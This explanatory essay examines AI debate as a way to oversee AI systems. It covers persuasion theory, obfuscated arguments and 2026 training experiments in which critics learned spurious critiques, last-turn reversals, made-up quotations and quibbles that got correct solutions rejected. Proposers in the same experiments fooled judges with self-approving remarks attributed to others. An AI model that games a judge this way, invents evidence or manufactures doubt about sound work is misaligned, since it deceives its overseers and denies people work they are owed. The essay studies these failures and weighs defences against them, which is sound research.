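Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that Bayes' rule imposes only one restriction on this kind of persuasion. The judge's credence after the evidence, averaged over everything the judge might hear, must equal the judge's credence before it. They call a distribution of credences that meets this condition Bayes plausible.

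The same reasoning gives a limit for the critic. Let p be the judge's initial credence that a proposal is sound, and suppose p is above t, so that the judge would accept without a debate. The critic wants the judge down at the threshold as often as possible. It should push the judge no lower than that, since extra doubt wins nothing more, and on all other proposals it should let the judge become certain that they are sound. If the judge ends at t with probability x and at 1 otherwise, the average must come out at p:

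xt + (1 − x) = p, so x = (1 − p) / (1 − t).

With p at 90% and t at 75%, x is 0.10/0.25, or 40%. In terms of patches, 10 out of 100 are unsafe. The critic objects to all 10 and to 30 of the 90 safe ones. Each patch it objects to is then 75% likely to be safe, and the judge rejects all 40. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a judge who is indifferent does what the persuader wants. If the judge accepts at exactly 75%, the critic has to aim a hair lower, and can get as close to 40% as it likes.)

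The table gives the limits for a judge who starts at 90%.

| Acceptance threshold | Cost of false acceptance, relative to false rejection | Likelihood ratio the critic needs | Most rejections per 100 patches | Safe patches among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 9 | 20 | 10 |
| 75% | 3 | 3 | 40 | 30 |
| 80% | 4 | 2.25 | 50 | 40 |
| 95% | 19 | none | 100 | 90 |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% doubles the rejections a critic can obtain and triples the safe patches among them, though the number of unsafe patches does not change. Caution about false acceptance is reasonable, but it also makes doubt easier to produce.

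At a threshold of 75%, the judge does equally well with or without the critic. Without it, the judge accepts all 100 patches and lets in 10 holes, each counted as a loss of 3. With it, the judge lets in no holes but rejects 30 safe patches, each counted as a loss of 1. The total loss is 30 either way, so the critic's objections to safe patches cancel the benefit of its finding every hole.

This gain comes from the threshold. The judge would accept the patches the critic leaves alone at 90% confidence, so the critic loses nothing by making the judge certain of them. The higher confidence in those patches leaves room in the average for more doubt about others. In another example, Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a lobbying group that funds a study for a politician who can set a policy anywhere on a scale. Depending on how closely the group's aims match the politician's, its best choice is either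 a fully revealing study or no study. They point out that this does not fit the many industry-funded studies that seem to favour the industry. One explanation they offer is that the intended audience is not fully rational, which Bramoullé and Orset also assumed.

### When the limit is too high or too low

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor commits to an investigation in advance and reports the result honestly. A critic that can say anything has much less power over a rational judge. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) considers the same trial with a prosecutor who has nothing to back up his claims, and the judge ignores him and always acquits. Likewise, a rational judge at 90% would ignore a critic whose warnings carried no penalty and could not be checked. Such a critic cannot stick to objecting to 30 safe patches out of 90, because it can only gain by objecting to the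 rest as well, and once it objects to all of them, its objections carry no information.

Showing real evidence does not fully replace commitment. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) finds that a persuader who knows the truth and chooses which evidence to show generally cannot reach the best outcome when that outcome involves chance, as it does for the innocent defendants in the trial. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) identifies cases in which the persuader can reach it if the judge has a suitable way to punish a suspicious report. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that their figure is an upper limit on what the persuader can gain, regardless of how much it can commit to. So for a threshold of 75%, a lone critic facing a rational judge gets a rejection rate between 0% and 40%.

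Training may give a critic something close to commitment, because its behavior settles over thousands of debates. A judge who learns from the same debates can find out how often the critic objects to safe patches. But the 40% limit protects only a judge who knows how strong the evidence from an objection is, and it fails in the other direction if the judge does not learn. Suppose the critic's objections once had a likelihood ratio of 3, and the judge still believes they do, but the critic now objects to everything. With a threshold just above 75%, the judge rejects all 100 patches.

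The critic also needs to know the judge's threshold for approving a patch. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) notes that a prosecutor may be unsure how the judge weighs a wrongful conviction against a wrongful acquittal, and *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who does not know how common guilt is. A critic that brings the judge's confidence that a patch is safe down to 75% gains nothing if the judge approves at 70%. An unsure critic therefore has reason to object to fewer safe patches, which makes each objection more convincing. This protection for safe patches is probably weaker in AI training than in court, because the critic can learn the threshold by trial and error.

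The judge may also be able to run a test. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that a judge left exactly at the threshold would benefit from even a little more information. Suppose every safe patch passes the team's test and half of the unsafe ones fail. If the critic has objected to 10 unsafe patches and 30 safe ones, 35 of the 40 pass. Each of those is now about 86% likely to be safe, so the judge accepts them and the critic's 40 rejections fall to 5. A critic that expects the test would object to only 15 safe patches, so that the patches that pass are still only 75% likely to be safe. Even a test that misses half the unsafe patches therefore lowers the critic's limit from 40 rejections to 25.

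### What an informed opponent changes

So far the proposer has said nothing. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) adds a defence attorney who wants acquittals and can also choose any investigation. A defence attorney acting alone would gather no evidence, because the judge acquits by default. A critic facing a 95% threshold is in the same position and does best to keep quiet. With both attorneys in the model, the only stable outcome is that the judge learns the truth. The conviction rate falls from 60% to 30%, and every convicted defendant is guilty.

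In the patch debate, the critic's 40 rejections would fall to 10. Whenever the critic leaves the judge at the threshold, the judge is about to reject the patch, so the proposer has nothing to lose by producing more evidence, which may show that the patch is safe. When the judge is leaning towards acceptance but isn't certain, the critic has the same reason to produce more, so neither side is content to stop until the judge is sure.

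Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine when a decision maker can rely on what interested parties report. If the decision maker is sophisticated and knows the relevant variables and what each party wants, even a single interested party may be enough. Such a decision maker is sceptical, and assumes that a critic who tested the patch and reports no failure found none. If the decision maker is unsophisticated or badly informed, competition between the parties does not generally solve the problem. But when their interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for a knowledgeable, sceptical decision maker. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate one of the paper's findings as a rule that everything comes out if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

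The incentives in AI debate seem to fit this description, since the proposer wants the judge to know when a patch is safe and the critic wants the judge to know when it is not. But Milgrom and Roberts were writing about verifiable information, so a party who wants the truth known must also be able to show it. Vaccari (2023) observes that relying on interested parties works when they are strongly deterred from lying, and that in many situations they are not. A judge can verify that a particular file makes the program overwrite its memory, but can't verify the claim that some file might do so, and the proposer may have no way to show that no such file exists.

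When arguments can be verified, a judge can learn which side has more evidence even from a debate that looks tied. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who asks two economists about the effects of minimum wages. Each must give four historical examples for their side. One economist has 32 to choose from and the other has 8, but the politician doesn't know which, and both can easily find four. The politician can still tell them apart by announcing an arbitrary preference in advance, such as for countries with seven letters in their names, because the economist with more examples is more likely to meet it.

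One rule they analyse ranks every possible set of four examples at random and picks whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The better-supported economist has 35,960 sets to choose from and the other has 70, so the wrong one wins only about 0.2% of the time. But finding a good rule for an arbitrary debate can be very hard computationally, and this one depends on the better side having many more valid arguments. The proposer of a sound patch may have only a few tests to show, while an AI critic can keep raising suspicions indefinitely. The rule would help only if the judge could check each suspicion and reject the baseless ones.

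Gentzkow and Kamenica's result also assumes that the judge can take in everything without effort. They say that no party in their model can drown out another with useless messages, so the worst anyone can do is stay silent. They also mention later work in which the parties speak in turn, as AI debaters usually do. In that setting, adding a party can reduce what the judge learns.

In Kovařík and Carey's model, each debater has N turns and reveals one fact per turn. If the answer depends on at most N facts, either debater can reveal all of them, and the debate reaches the correct answer. If it depends on even one more, the result can be as wrong as possible. The shortage of turns can hurt one side much more than the other. When a claim is true only if several conditions all hold, its defender may have to show every one of them, while the opponent only has to avoid helping.

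Suppose the patch is safe only if ten separate length checks all work, and the judge independently gives each a 99% chance. The judge starts out about 90% confident that the patch is safe. If the threshold for accepting it is 95%, a proposer who can show that five of the checks work raises that confidence to 95.1%, and the judge accepts. If the debate has room for only four, the judge's confidence reaches only 94.1%, and the judge rejects a sound patch even though the critic made no argument against it.

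## How a debater raises doubt that an honest opponent cannot settle

The proposer who had room for only four length checks knew what to show next, and with six more turns could have shown the judge that the patch was safe. But a debater sometimes knows that the opponent's conclusion is wrong without knowing which step of the argument contains the mistake. They can then tell the judge only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest critic can say the same about an argument that has no mistake.

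### A flaw that neither debater can find

In Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, the debaters knew a fair amount of physics. The judges were online workers who had answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly but had got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so they were attentive but unlikely to know the answers. Each debater supported their answer with sub-claims. The debate then moved to one of these, which its author supported with further sub-claims, and so on until the judge could assess a single claim. The full argument is a tree, with the answer at the top and simple claims, called leaves, at the bottom.

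Barnes and Christiano changed the debate rules several times to stop dishonest debaters from exploiting them, but found no fix for obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is wrong, but the argument has too many steps for them to search for the flaw. The honest debater can at best say that any given step has a small chance of being wrong, which is accurate but gives the judge no specific step to check. Shah and colleagues note that an honest debater who tries to name the false step can only guess.

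If both debaters can argue like this, neither can show a flaw in the other's case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore describes obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. In an interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Barnes said that her team worried about forced draws as much as about dishonest wins, because debate is useless if it always ends in a draw. When there is a default verdict, a forced draw is also a win for the side the default favours.

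Barnes and Christiano describe how to build these arguments. The debater looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, then repeats the procedure. After many rounds, either the debater is defending something true, or they have collected enough false but plausible assumptions to make a false answer easy to defend.

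The sub-claim's 50% probability of being true matters because it leaves the opponent with no better place to attack. The opponent would challenge the sub-claim if it were almost certainly false, or the step from the sub-claim to the answer if it were almost certainly true.

### Four claims, exactly one of them false

Barnes and Christiano also work through the recipe in formal logic, where one can count the false claims exactly. The statement "A ⇒ F" means "if A, then F", and it is false only when A is true and F is false. Suppose a debater has to defend F, which is false. They choose a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and make two claims:

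(1) A

(2) A ⇒ F

Together these would prove F, so they cannot both be true. If A is true, (2) is false, and if A is false, (1) is false. The debater now defends each claim in a similar way, using two more statements, B and C, which also have a 50% chance of being true:

(1.1) B ⇒ A

(1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

(2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

(2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Suppose A and C are both true. Claims (1.1) and (1.2) both end in A, so they are true. A ⇒ F is false, because A is true and F is false. Claim (2.1) is false because it has a true premise and a false conclusion. Claim (2.2) is true because its premise is (2.1), and an implication with a false premise counts as true. The other cases work the same way.

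| A | B or C | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | (2.1) |
| True | C is false | (2.2) |
| False | B is true | (1.1) |
| False | B is false | (1.2) |

If A, B and C are independent, each row has a 25% chance. Anyone who cannot tell whether the three statements are true can be certain that one of the four claims is false but has no idea which one.

The debater can keep splitting claims to any depth. Splitting a true claim in this way produces two true claims, and splitting a false one produces one true claim and one false one, so the tree always has exactly one false leaf. The number of leaves doubles at every level. Checking one leaf at random finds the false one 25% of the time in a tree of two levels, about 3% of the time with five levels (32 leaves), and about 0.1% of the time with ten (1,024 leaves). A tree of twenty levels has more than a million leaves.

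The chance of finding a single false leaf rises only in proportion to the number of leaves checked. Suppose a judge thinks an argument with 1,024 leaves is equally likely to be sound or to have exactly one false leaf. To become 90% confident that it is sound, the judge would have to check about 910 leaves and find nothing wrong. If the argument could fail only when at least a tenth of its leaves were false, about 21 clean checks would be enough. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only with arguments that are small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to fail only if they have many flaws.

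Barnes's team made up several obfuscated arguments, about melting icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Judging by eye, the team saw no easy way to find the flaw in any of them except by checking every claim. These examples suggest that the tactic can work, but they don't measure how often it does. Barnes told AXRP that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can do this in general.

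### The same complaint against a true argument

Now suppose the argument is correct. It is complex, and so many of its steps have to hold that even a few errors would invalidate it. It is also too long for anyone to find an error by searching at random. The dishonest debater says that the argument contains enough errors to invalidate it, but claims not to know where they are.

In the patch debate, the proposer might argue that the new code is safe because it handles file lengths correctly in each of 30 places. A critic who has found no mistake can reply that a mistake in any one of them would let an attacker in, and that it would be surprising if a programmer got all 30 right.

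The judge sees nearly the same exchange whether a complicated argument is true or obfuscated. One debater says a flaw is unlikely enough that the judge can trust the argument, and the other says a flaw is too likely. Checking a step rarely helps the judge tell which it is, because every step of a true argument is correct and so is almost every step of an obfuscated one. If one of an obfuscated argument's 1,024 leaves is false, a judge who checks ten at random will find no error 99% of the time.

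The honest debater might still win by persuading the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. Barnes and Christiano therefore add the condition that the honest debater cannot convince the judge of this. It may be false, or the honest debater may not know whether it is true. The debater may also know it from long experience with similar problems but be unable to convey that experience to the judge.

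Under these conditions, designers must either reject some sound arguments or accept some false ones. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) chose to reject some sound ones in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Their protocol rejects an argument if small changes in the probabilities of its sub-claims would overturn the conclusion, because it has no way to separate the true arguments of this kind from the false ones. A proposer can still win by finding an argument for the same answer that is less sensitive to such changes, if there is one.

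Barnes and Christiano illustrate the symmetry with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The debaters dispute whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, which can establish that a number is not prime without finding its factors. They support the result with two claims, that a certain lemma is true and that it implies the test is always right when it classifies a number as not prime. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. They choose X so that each claim seems equally likely to be the false one.

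The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. If they could reliably tell which, they could factor the number by repeating the test on narrower and narrower ranges. But the dishonest debater can give the same reply to the honest proof, saying that one of its two claims is wrong and claiming not to know which. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also describes a much longer version of the false argument, in which the dishonest debater divides the possible factors into many intervals and claims that each contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false, and the opponent has to check every interval to find them.

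Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate. The judge could learn that finding a mistake in the primality proof is much easier than factoring the number. The judge would then be unconvinced by an opponent who says the proof is wrong but can't find the mistake, without holding it against an opponent who can't name a factor. The proof is also fairly short, so someone could check it. In less familiar subjects, the judge may have no idea which flaws should be easy to find.

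Even experts can misjudge this. In 1998 the mathematician Carlos Simpson published a paper suggesting that a result by Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov might contain a mistake, as Nautilus recounts. Simpson claimed to have a counterexample but could not say where their proof went wrong. His doubt was honest and correct, but Voevodsky, who later won the Fields Medal, went through the details for years and stayed convinced until 2013 that the result was right.

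A counterexample is still much better than a bare suspicion, because it is evidence against the conclusion whether or not anyone finds the faulty step. A malformed file that broke the patched program would be a counterexample, even if nobody knew which of the 30 places was responsible.

### How small doubts add up

A critic can cast doubt on a long argument by making each step look slightly less certain, without making any single step look doubtful. Barnes and Christiano show part of an honest argument tree that already has around 30 claims with less than half of it filled in. The largest disagreement over any leaf is between about 100% and 96%. If an argument has 30 independent steps that must all hold, and each holds with probability p, the whole argument holds with probability p³⁰. That is 74% when p is 99%, but only 29% when p is 96%.

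So even if the judge is 99% sure of each step, the argument falls just short of a 75% acceptance threshold. To meet a 95% threshold, the judge would have to be more than 99.8% sure of each step. Few people can tell a 1% chance of error from a 4% chance by reading a step, yet the overall result depends on the difference. Barnes and Christiano found that a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a leaf, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

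Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if learning that one step holds doesn't change the probability that the others do. In many arguments, steps hold or fail together. If all 30 places in the patch call the same length-checking function and depend only on whether it works, then being 96% sure of each place means being 96% sure of them all. The proposer should point this out and have the judge check the function once. Without knowing how the steps are related, one can say only that the argument's chance of holding is between 0% and 96% when each step has a 96% chance, and between 70% and 99% when each has a 99% chance. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of related steps as if they were independent can therefore greatly exaggerate the risk.

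For an obfuscated argument, the same mistake makes the risk look too small. Each leaf in the 1,024-leaf logic tree is about 99.9% likely to be true. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 37% chance that all of them are true, but the real chance is zero because one leaf is always false.

To deal with this, Barnes and Christiano have debaters give the probability of each claim, assuming the earlier ones are true. For the four logic claims, the honest debater would say 75%, then 67%, then 50%, then 0%, because the fourth must be false if the first three are true. Multiplying such probabilities gives the right answer whether or not the steps are independent. The method lets an honest debater express what they know, but a dishonest critic can give the same four numbers for a true argument.

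The 29% is also only the chance that all 30 steps of the argument hold, not the chance that the patch is safe. Even if a step fails, another part of the program may block the attack. The judge may also have other evidence, such as test results or the record of similar patches. If a critic gets the judge to treat the chance that one argument holds as the chance that its conclusion is true, the critic has created doubt that the evidence does not support.

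### Other doubts and what would answer them

Doubt is hardest to answer when the critic claims that the argument has a flaw but doesn't say where, because the proposer has nothing specific to refute. The proposer then needs evidence that the critic would have found a flaw if there were one, a complete check of the argument, or separate evidence for the conclusion.

A critic can also complain that the proposer has not proved some minor step. For example, the patch may rely on a library never returning a negative length, which the proposer has only asserted. The judge can check this step because the critic has named it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a code review that narrows to a single library function. The coder cites the library's documentation, the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version, and the judge only has to check the version number.

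However, a true step can be hard to prove in the time available. In one of the iceberg debates that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the honest side would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one particular claim, because the debater had not thought enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it. To recover, they would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including the buoyancy of the surrounding air. Each new proof can also give the critic more minor steps to question. A judge should therefore ask how likely the step is to be false, not just whether the proposer has proved it.

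Some doubts come from an ambiguous question or term. Barnes told AXRP that in a debate about icebergs with different things inside them, a debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one place and the ice plus an air bubble in another. Each statement looked fine by itself. A definition resolves this kind of doubt if someone other than the debaters supplies it. Barnes and Christiano appointed a "question-definer" who knew about as much physics as the judges and explained what the problem meant without seeing the debate. To establish what a debater meant by its own terms, they proposed cross-examining a saved copy of the debater.

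Ambiguity also caused problems in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), in which people at New York University debated questions about short stories. In 13% of the debates that judges got wrong, the question had a false premise or the official answer was plainly wrong, and in 17% the judge had misread or misinterpreted the question. Judges in that study could try to work out what the question's author had meant. When a real user asks an ambiguous question, the right reading depends on what the user wants, so the debaters may have to ask the user. For example, the critic of the patch could argue for a long time about whether "safe" covers an attacker who already has a password, but the software team can settle this by briefly saying what they meant.

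Finally, a critic can demand a stricter standard. It might accept every test result but say that code this exposed needs a formal proof. More tests can't settle this, because the dispute is about how much evidence is enough. The team can respond by setting the acceptance threshold before the debate and asking the critic which result would satisfy it. The tobacco companies never named a result that would satisfy them. The critic may be right that the threshold is too low, but in that case the team should raise it for future patches. If the critic can raise the threshold during a debate and be rewarded for it, it will learn to do so whether or not the patch is risky.

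### How to respond to an unlocated flaw

One commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument looks obfuscated. A reply agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons might be hard to defend. An experienced physicist may feel that an approach makes a problem needlessly messy but be unable to justify that feeling to a layperson. Barnes made a similar point on the AXRP podcast. In a mechanics debate, she might notice that an argument about forces was more complicated than one about energy, but in quantum physics she would have no idea which arguments were reasonable.

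The more obvious signs of an obfuscated argument are unreliable. An obfuscated argument differs from the reasoning that led the debater to their belief, but an honest one may too, because experts use shortcuts that they have to spell out or justify for a judge. Obfuscated arguments are also long and depend on every step, but the same can be true of honest ones. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* was more hopeful, because the dishonest debater has to spread the likely error thinly over many leaves. This is easy with prime factors but may be hard in many other subjects, and people may be able to know that it is hard.

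The honest debater can also test what its opponent is able to do. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes such a test for an opponent who claims to know that a range contains no factors. The honest debater multiplies two primes of its own choosing and asks a fresh copy of the opponent a similar question about the product. If the copy says that a range is empty when the honest debater knows it contains a factor, the copy has made a claim it couldn't support. This requires test questions that look just like the real ones and have answers the honest debater secretly knows. Such questions are hard to make for some problems based on cryptographic hash functions. The opponent may also just say that it doesn't know.

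A software team could test its critic the same way, by planting holes in some patches and counting how many the critic finds. Suppose it finds and demonstrates 90% of them, and real holes are no harder to find. If the critic then claims that a new patch has a hole but can't show one, that failure is evidence that the patch is sound. A judge who was 90% confident in the patch beforehand should become about 99% confident. But this works only if the critic has a reason to reveal every hole it finds. When unresolved disputes end in rejection, the critic may do better by only hinting at a hole.

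Another commenter proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in language the judge can follow, so that each can quote any unsupported passage in the other's. This works for arguments short enough to write down, but it reduces what debate can settle from PSPACE to the complexity class MA, which roughly covers questions whose answers have short proofs a fast checker can verify. Barnes and Christiano note that if someone can check every step, the debaters could hand in their proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could look for flaws without any debate.

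For large tasks, the written argument may be too long to produce. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say a coder would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. An AI may also reach its answer through shortcuts that people can't check. If the AI needs 10,000 steps and a version people can check needs the square of that number, the written argument has 100 million steps. Human experts face a milder form of this problem. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident far more often than they can write an argument, in a reasonable time, that a layperson could check step by step to reach the same confidence.

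Michael and colleagues offer some reassurance. They did not find obfuscated arguments to be "a significant problem in our setting", and classed only 4% of the wrongly judged debates as hard for an attentive judge to follow. But their debaters could quote the story and their judges could ask questions, neither of which was possible in the physics debates. The questions being debated also made it harder to mislead the judge. Debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so a few quotations were usually enough to decide the answer, and a flaw is harder to hide in such a short argument. Barnes and Christiano, by contrast, chose tricky questions to find the limits of debate, and their debaters looked for ways to break the rules.

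Michael and colleagues also acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed a winning strategy, and that on some questions the best play by both sides may be too complex for the judge and lead to a stalemate. As a last resort, they suggest that judges could decide a debate only when one side has positively proved its case. This rule would prevent a critic from winning just by saying that a flaw must exist somewhere, but it would also leave the debate unresolved when a proposer has a true argument that is too long to prove.

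## What critics learn when they are trained to get proposals rejected

Barnes and Christiano's debaters deliberately looked for ways to break the rules, but an AI critic can learn similar tactics just by being trained to win. Two experiments from the summer of 2026 show how this happens. Both trained a critic on mathematics problems with known answers, so the researchers could count how often the judge rejected a correct solution. In both, the critic ended up attacking nearly every solution, right or wrong, but the judge resisted these attacks much better in one experiment than in the other.

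### Harsh critiques and late reversals

The earlier experiment used Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, as both proposer and critic. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a widely used collection of competition questions. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the debates, and Qwen3-30B itself was the judge in further runs. Neither judge changed during training.

The researchers compared two debate formats. In two-turn debates, the proposer gives a solution, the critic attacks it and the judge decides. In four-turn debates, the proposer replies to the attack and the critic speaks again before the judge decides. The researchers also trained one proposer without a critic, which they expected to do worst, and another with rewards from an automatic answer checker, which they expected to do best. With the Llama judge, both debate formats performed between these two. With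 the Qwen judge, which could already tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly when training began, all four methods gave similar results.

The verdicts got worse while the proposers improved. In the four-turn debates, the Llama judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it increasingly rejected correct solutions. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and less severely.

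The transcripts show that the critic had learned to condemn every solution repeatedly and in emotional language, whether or not it contained a mistake. It would call a correct solution incomplete and "not sufficient as a proof". The researchers named these "spurious critiques". In four-turn debates, the critic also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then declare the solution incorrect in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

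The researchers gave two explanations. The critic always gained from a rejection, and nothing in its reward encouraged honesty. It also had the last word in both formats. (They suggested penalties for spurious critiques and simultaneous closing statements as possible repairs.)

A third factor is that the judge could not learn to discount a critic that objected to everything. Each training step involved 512 debates, so the judge had processed more than 50,000 critiques after 100 steps, but it kept no memory of them.

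These results come from a single random seed, so chance could explain some of the differences in accuracy. The researchers had also worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the proposer without a critic, which may make debate look better than it is. Chance is less likely to explain the false rejections, because they increased with both judges and the transcripts show how the critic obtained them.

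### A critic with a word limit

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, similar to those in AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The debaters' model, from the more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash class, started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

Without a critic, the proposer learned to fool the judge. It wrote remarks approving its own solution and attributed them to the judge or to an absent critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. Late in training, one solution to a puzzle about a secretary's letters reached the wrong answer but included comments such as "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win," and the judge accepted it. The judge's explanations also became more superficial during training, shrinking from about 3,000 words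 to 500.

With a critic, the proposer did not develop these habits, and its accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining. Debate also closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training without a critic and training with an answer checker. That figure is uncertain because it rests on a difference of two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues also point out that repeated attempts at the same problem are not independent, so their statistics understate the uncertainty.

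All of this depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour length. Kenton and colleagues add in a post about the work that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. They think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless designers restrain the players.

In the main runs, a critic that exceeded its word limit lost reward in proportion to the excess. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words led to similar accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game, though the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

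Even the restrained critic learned to object to almost everything. It often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. It had two main tactics. One was to point out steps that the proposer really had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. The other was to quibble over the wording of the problem, such as by asking whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's votes, but the critic's reward was its share of the votes, so even a vote or two gave it a higher reward than conceding.

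Telling critics to be honest did not stop them from learning to nitpick. Kenton and colleagues trained some critics with the prompt that told them not to concede when they found no error, and others with a prompt that called the critic an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth and told it to confirm correct solutions. Both groups ended up nitpicking in the same way, even though this went against the Honest Brokers' instructions. The critic in the Qwen experiment also learned to make spurious critiques, even though the experiment's prompts included a note about seeking the truth.

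A separate test suggests the critic's model could have learned to be more selective. Kenton and colleagues kept the proposer fixed and rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, which it learned to do reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or hard to change. Ordinary debate training rewards neither skill, but that doesn't prove the quibbles were manufactured doubt. Proving it would require comparing the quibbles with the critic's conclusions in its hidden reasoning.

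### What a weaker judge lets through

Kenton and colleagues also tested a weakened judge that depended more on the debaters. They turned off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The critic then mostly stopped discussing the mathematics, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and put its claims in bold and capitals. Nearly all its valid objections were that the proposer had copied something down wrongly.

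The weakened judge tracked the truth best when it saw both a critique and the proposer's rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no critic. With the rebuttal, the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had been under the ordinary judge with only a critique. The ordinary judge gained nothing from a rebuttal, which suggests that rebuttals mainly make up for checking that a weak judge can't do.

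In one sample debate with the weakened judge, the proposer had correctly solved the equation xʸ = yˣ where y is three-quarters of x. The critic asked the judge to look carefully at a derivative without identifying an error. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the solution. However, proposers did not generally become more restrained when they had a second turn; they too used bold type and capitals, and they accused the critic of misconduct.

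### Why the two results differ

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the problems. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH questions, and they think this led the researchers to handicap it by limiting how much it could write. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to report. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most 5% of debates, and any further reward has to come from false rejections. If 70% are correct, that limit rises to 30%.

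This probably made spurious critiques more attractive in the Qwen experiment, but it can't be the whole explanation. About a quarter of the Gemini solutions were wrong, and the critic still dominated the game when its length was unlimited. The Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens (pieces of words) per turn, or roughly 500 words, which is several times the limit that prevented this in the Gemini experiment. The two experiments therefore agree more on this point than their main results suggest.

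The judges differed too. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, while Flash Lite usually worked through the solution and the critique step by step. The Gemini judge was also told that the critic's job was to find flaws even in a correct solution, and that the verdict depended on the final answer. The Qwen critic won by objecting that solutions were not complete proofs, which should carry less weight when the judge has to rule only on the answer.

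The order of turns may also have mattered. The proposer spoke last in the longer Gemini debates, so the Qwen critic's late reversals would not have worked there.

Nobody has yet changed these factors one at a time. A useful next step would be to repeat the Qwen experiment with a 100-word limit. If the false rejections mostly disappeared, length would be the likely cause. If they remained, the judge or the easy problems would be more likely causes.

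### Critics that nobody trained

If training teaches a critic to bluff, designers could train only the proposer. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this idea without training any models. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 questions in programming, formal proof and grid puzzles, and 50 critiques of each solution. Choosing the solution the judge scores highest imitates the effect of training the proposer, and choosing the critique that most lowers a solution's score does the same for the critic.

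Adding a critic helped with programming and proofs, where it reduced judge hacking by the proposer. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of typical ones made no clear difference to how many of the selected solutions were correct, but the results were too uncertain to rule out a small effect in either direction.

A follow-up analysis posted with the results compared two ways of using extra critiques. Averaging the judge's score for a solution over many ordinary critiques made the score much more useful. Picking the harshest critique added little, except on programming questions when the proposer could also reply. If that result holds, asking for several independent critiques may be better than making one critic more aggressive.

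Kenton and colleagues concluded instead that the critic has to train alongside the proposer, because their preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without any critic. Runs that allowed draws did no better either. The two findings about fixed critics may be compatible. Picking the best of ten or twenty solutions puts only mild pressure on a critic, whereas a proposer that trains over many steps can learn which errors a fixed critic misses.

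The same limitation applies to the critic in Arcadia Alignment's study. Picking the best of ten critiques can only turn up things that Sonnet already writes, while training can also discover a formula that works on every question. In runs without a critic, Kenton and colleagues found that the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same across questions. Training is likely to find a harsh formula that sways the judge, because it can help the critic with every solution, not just one as a real error does.

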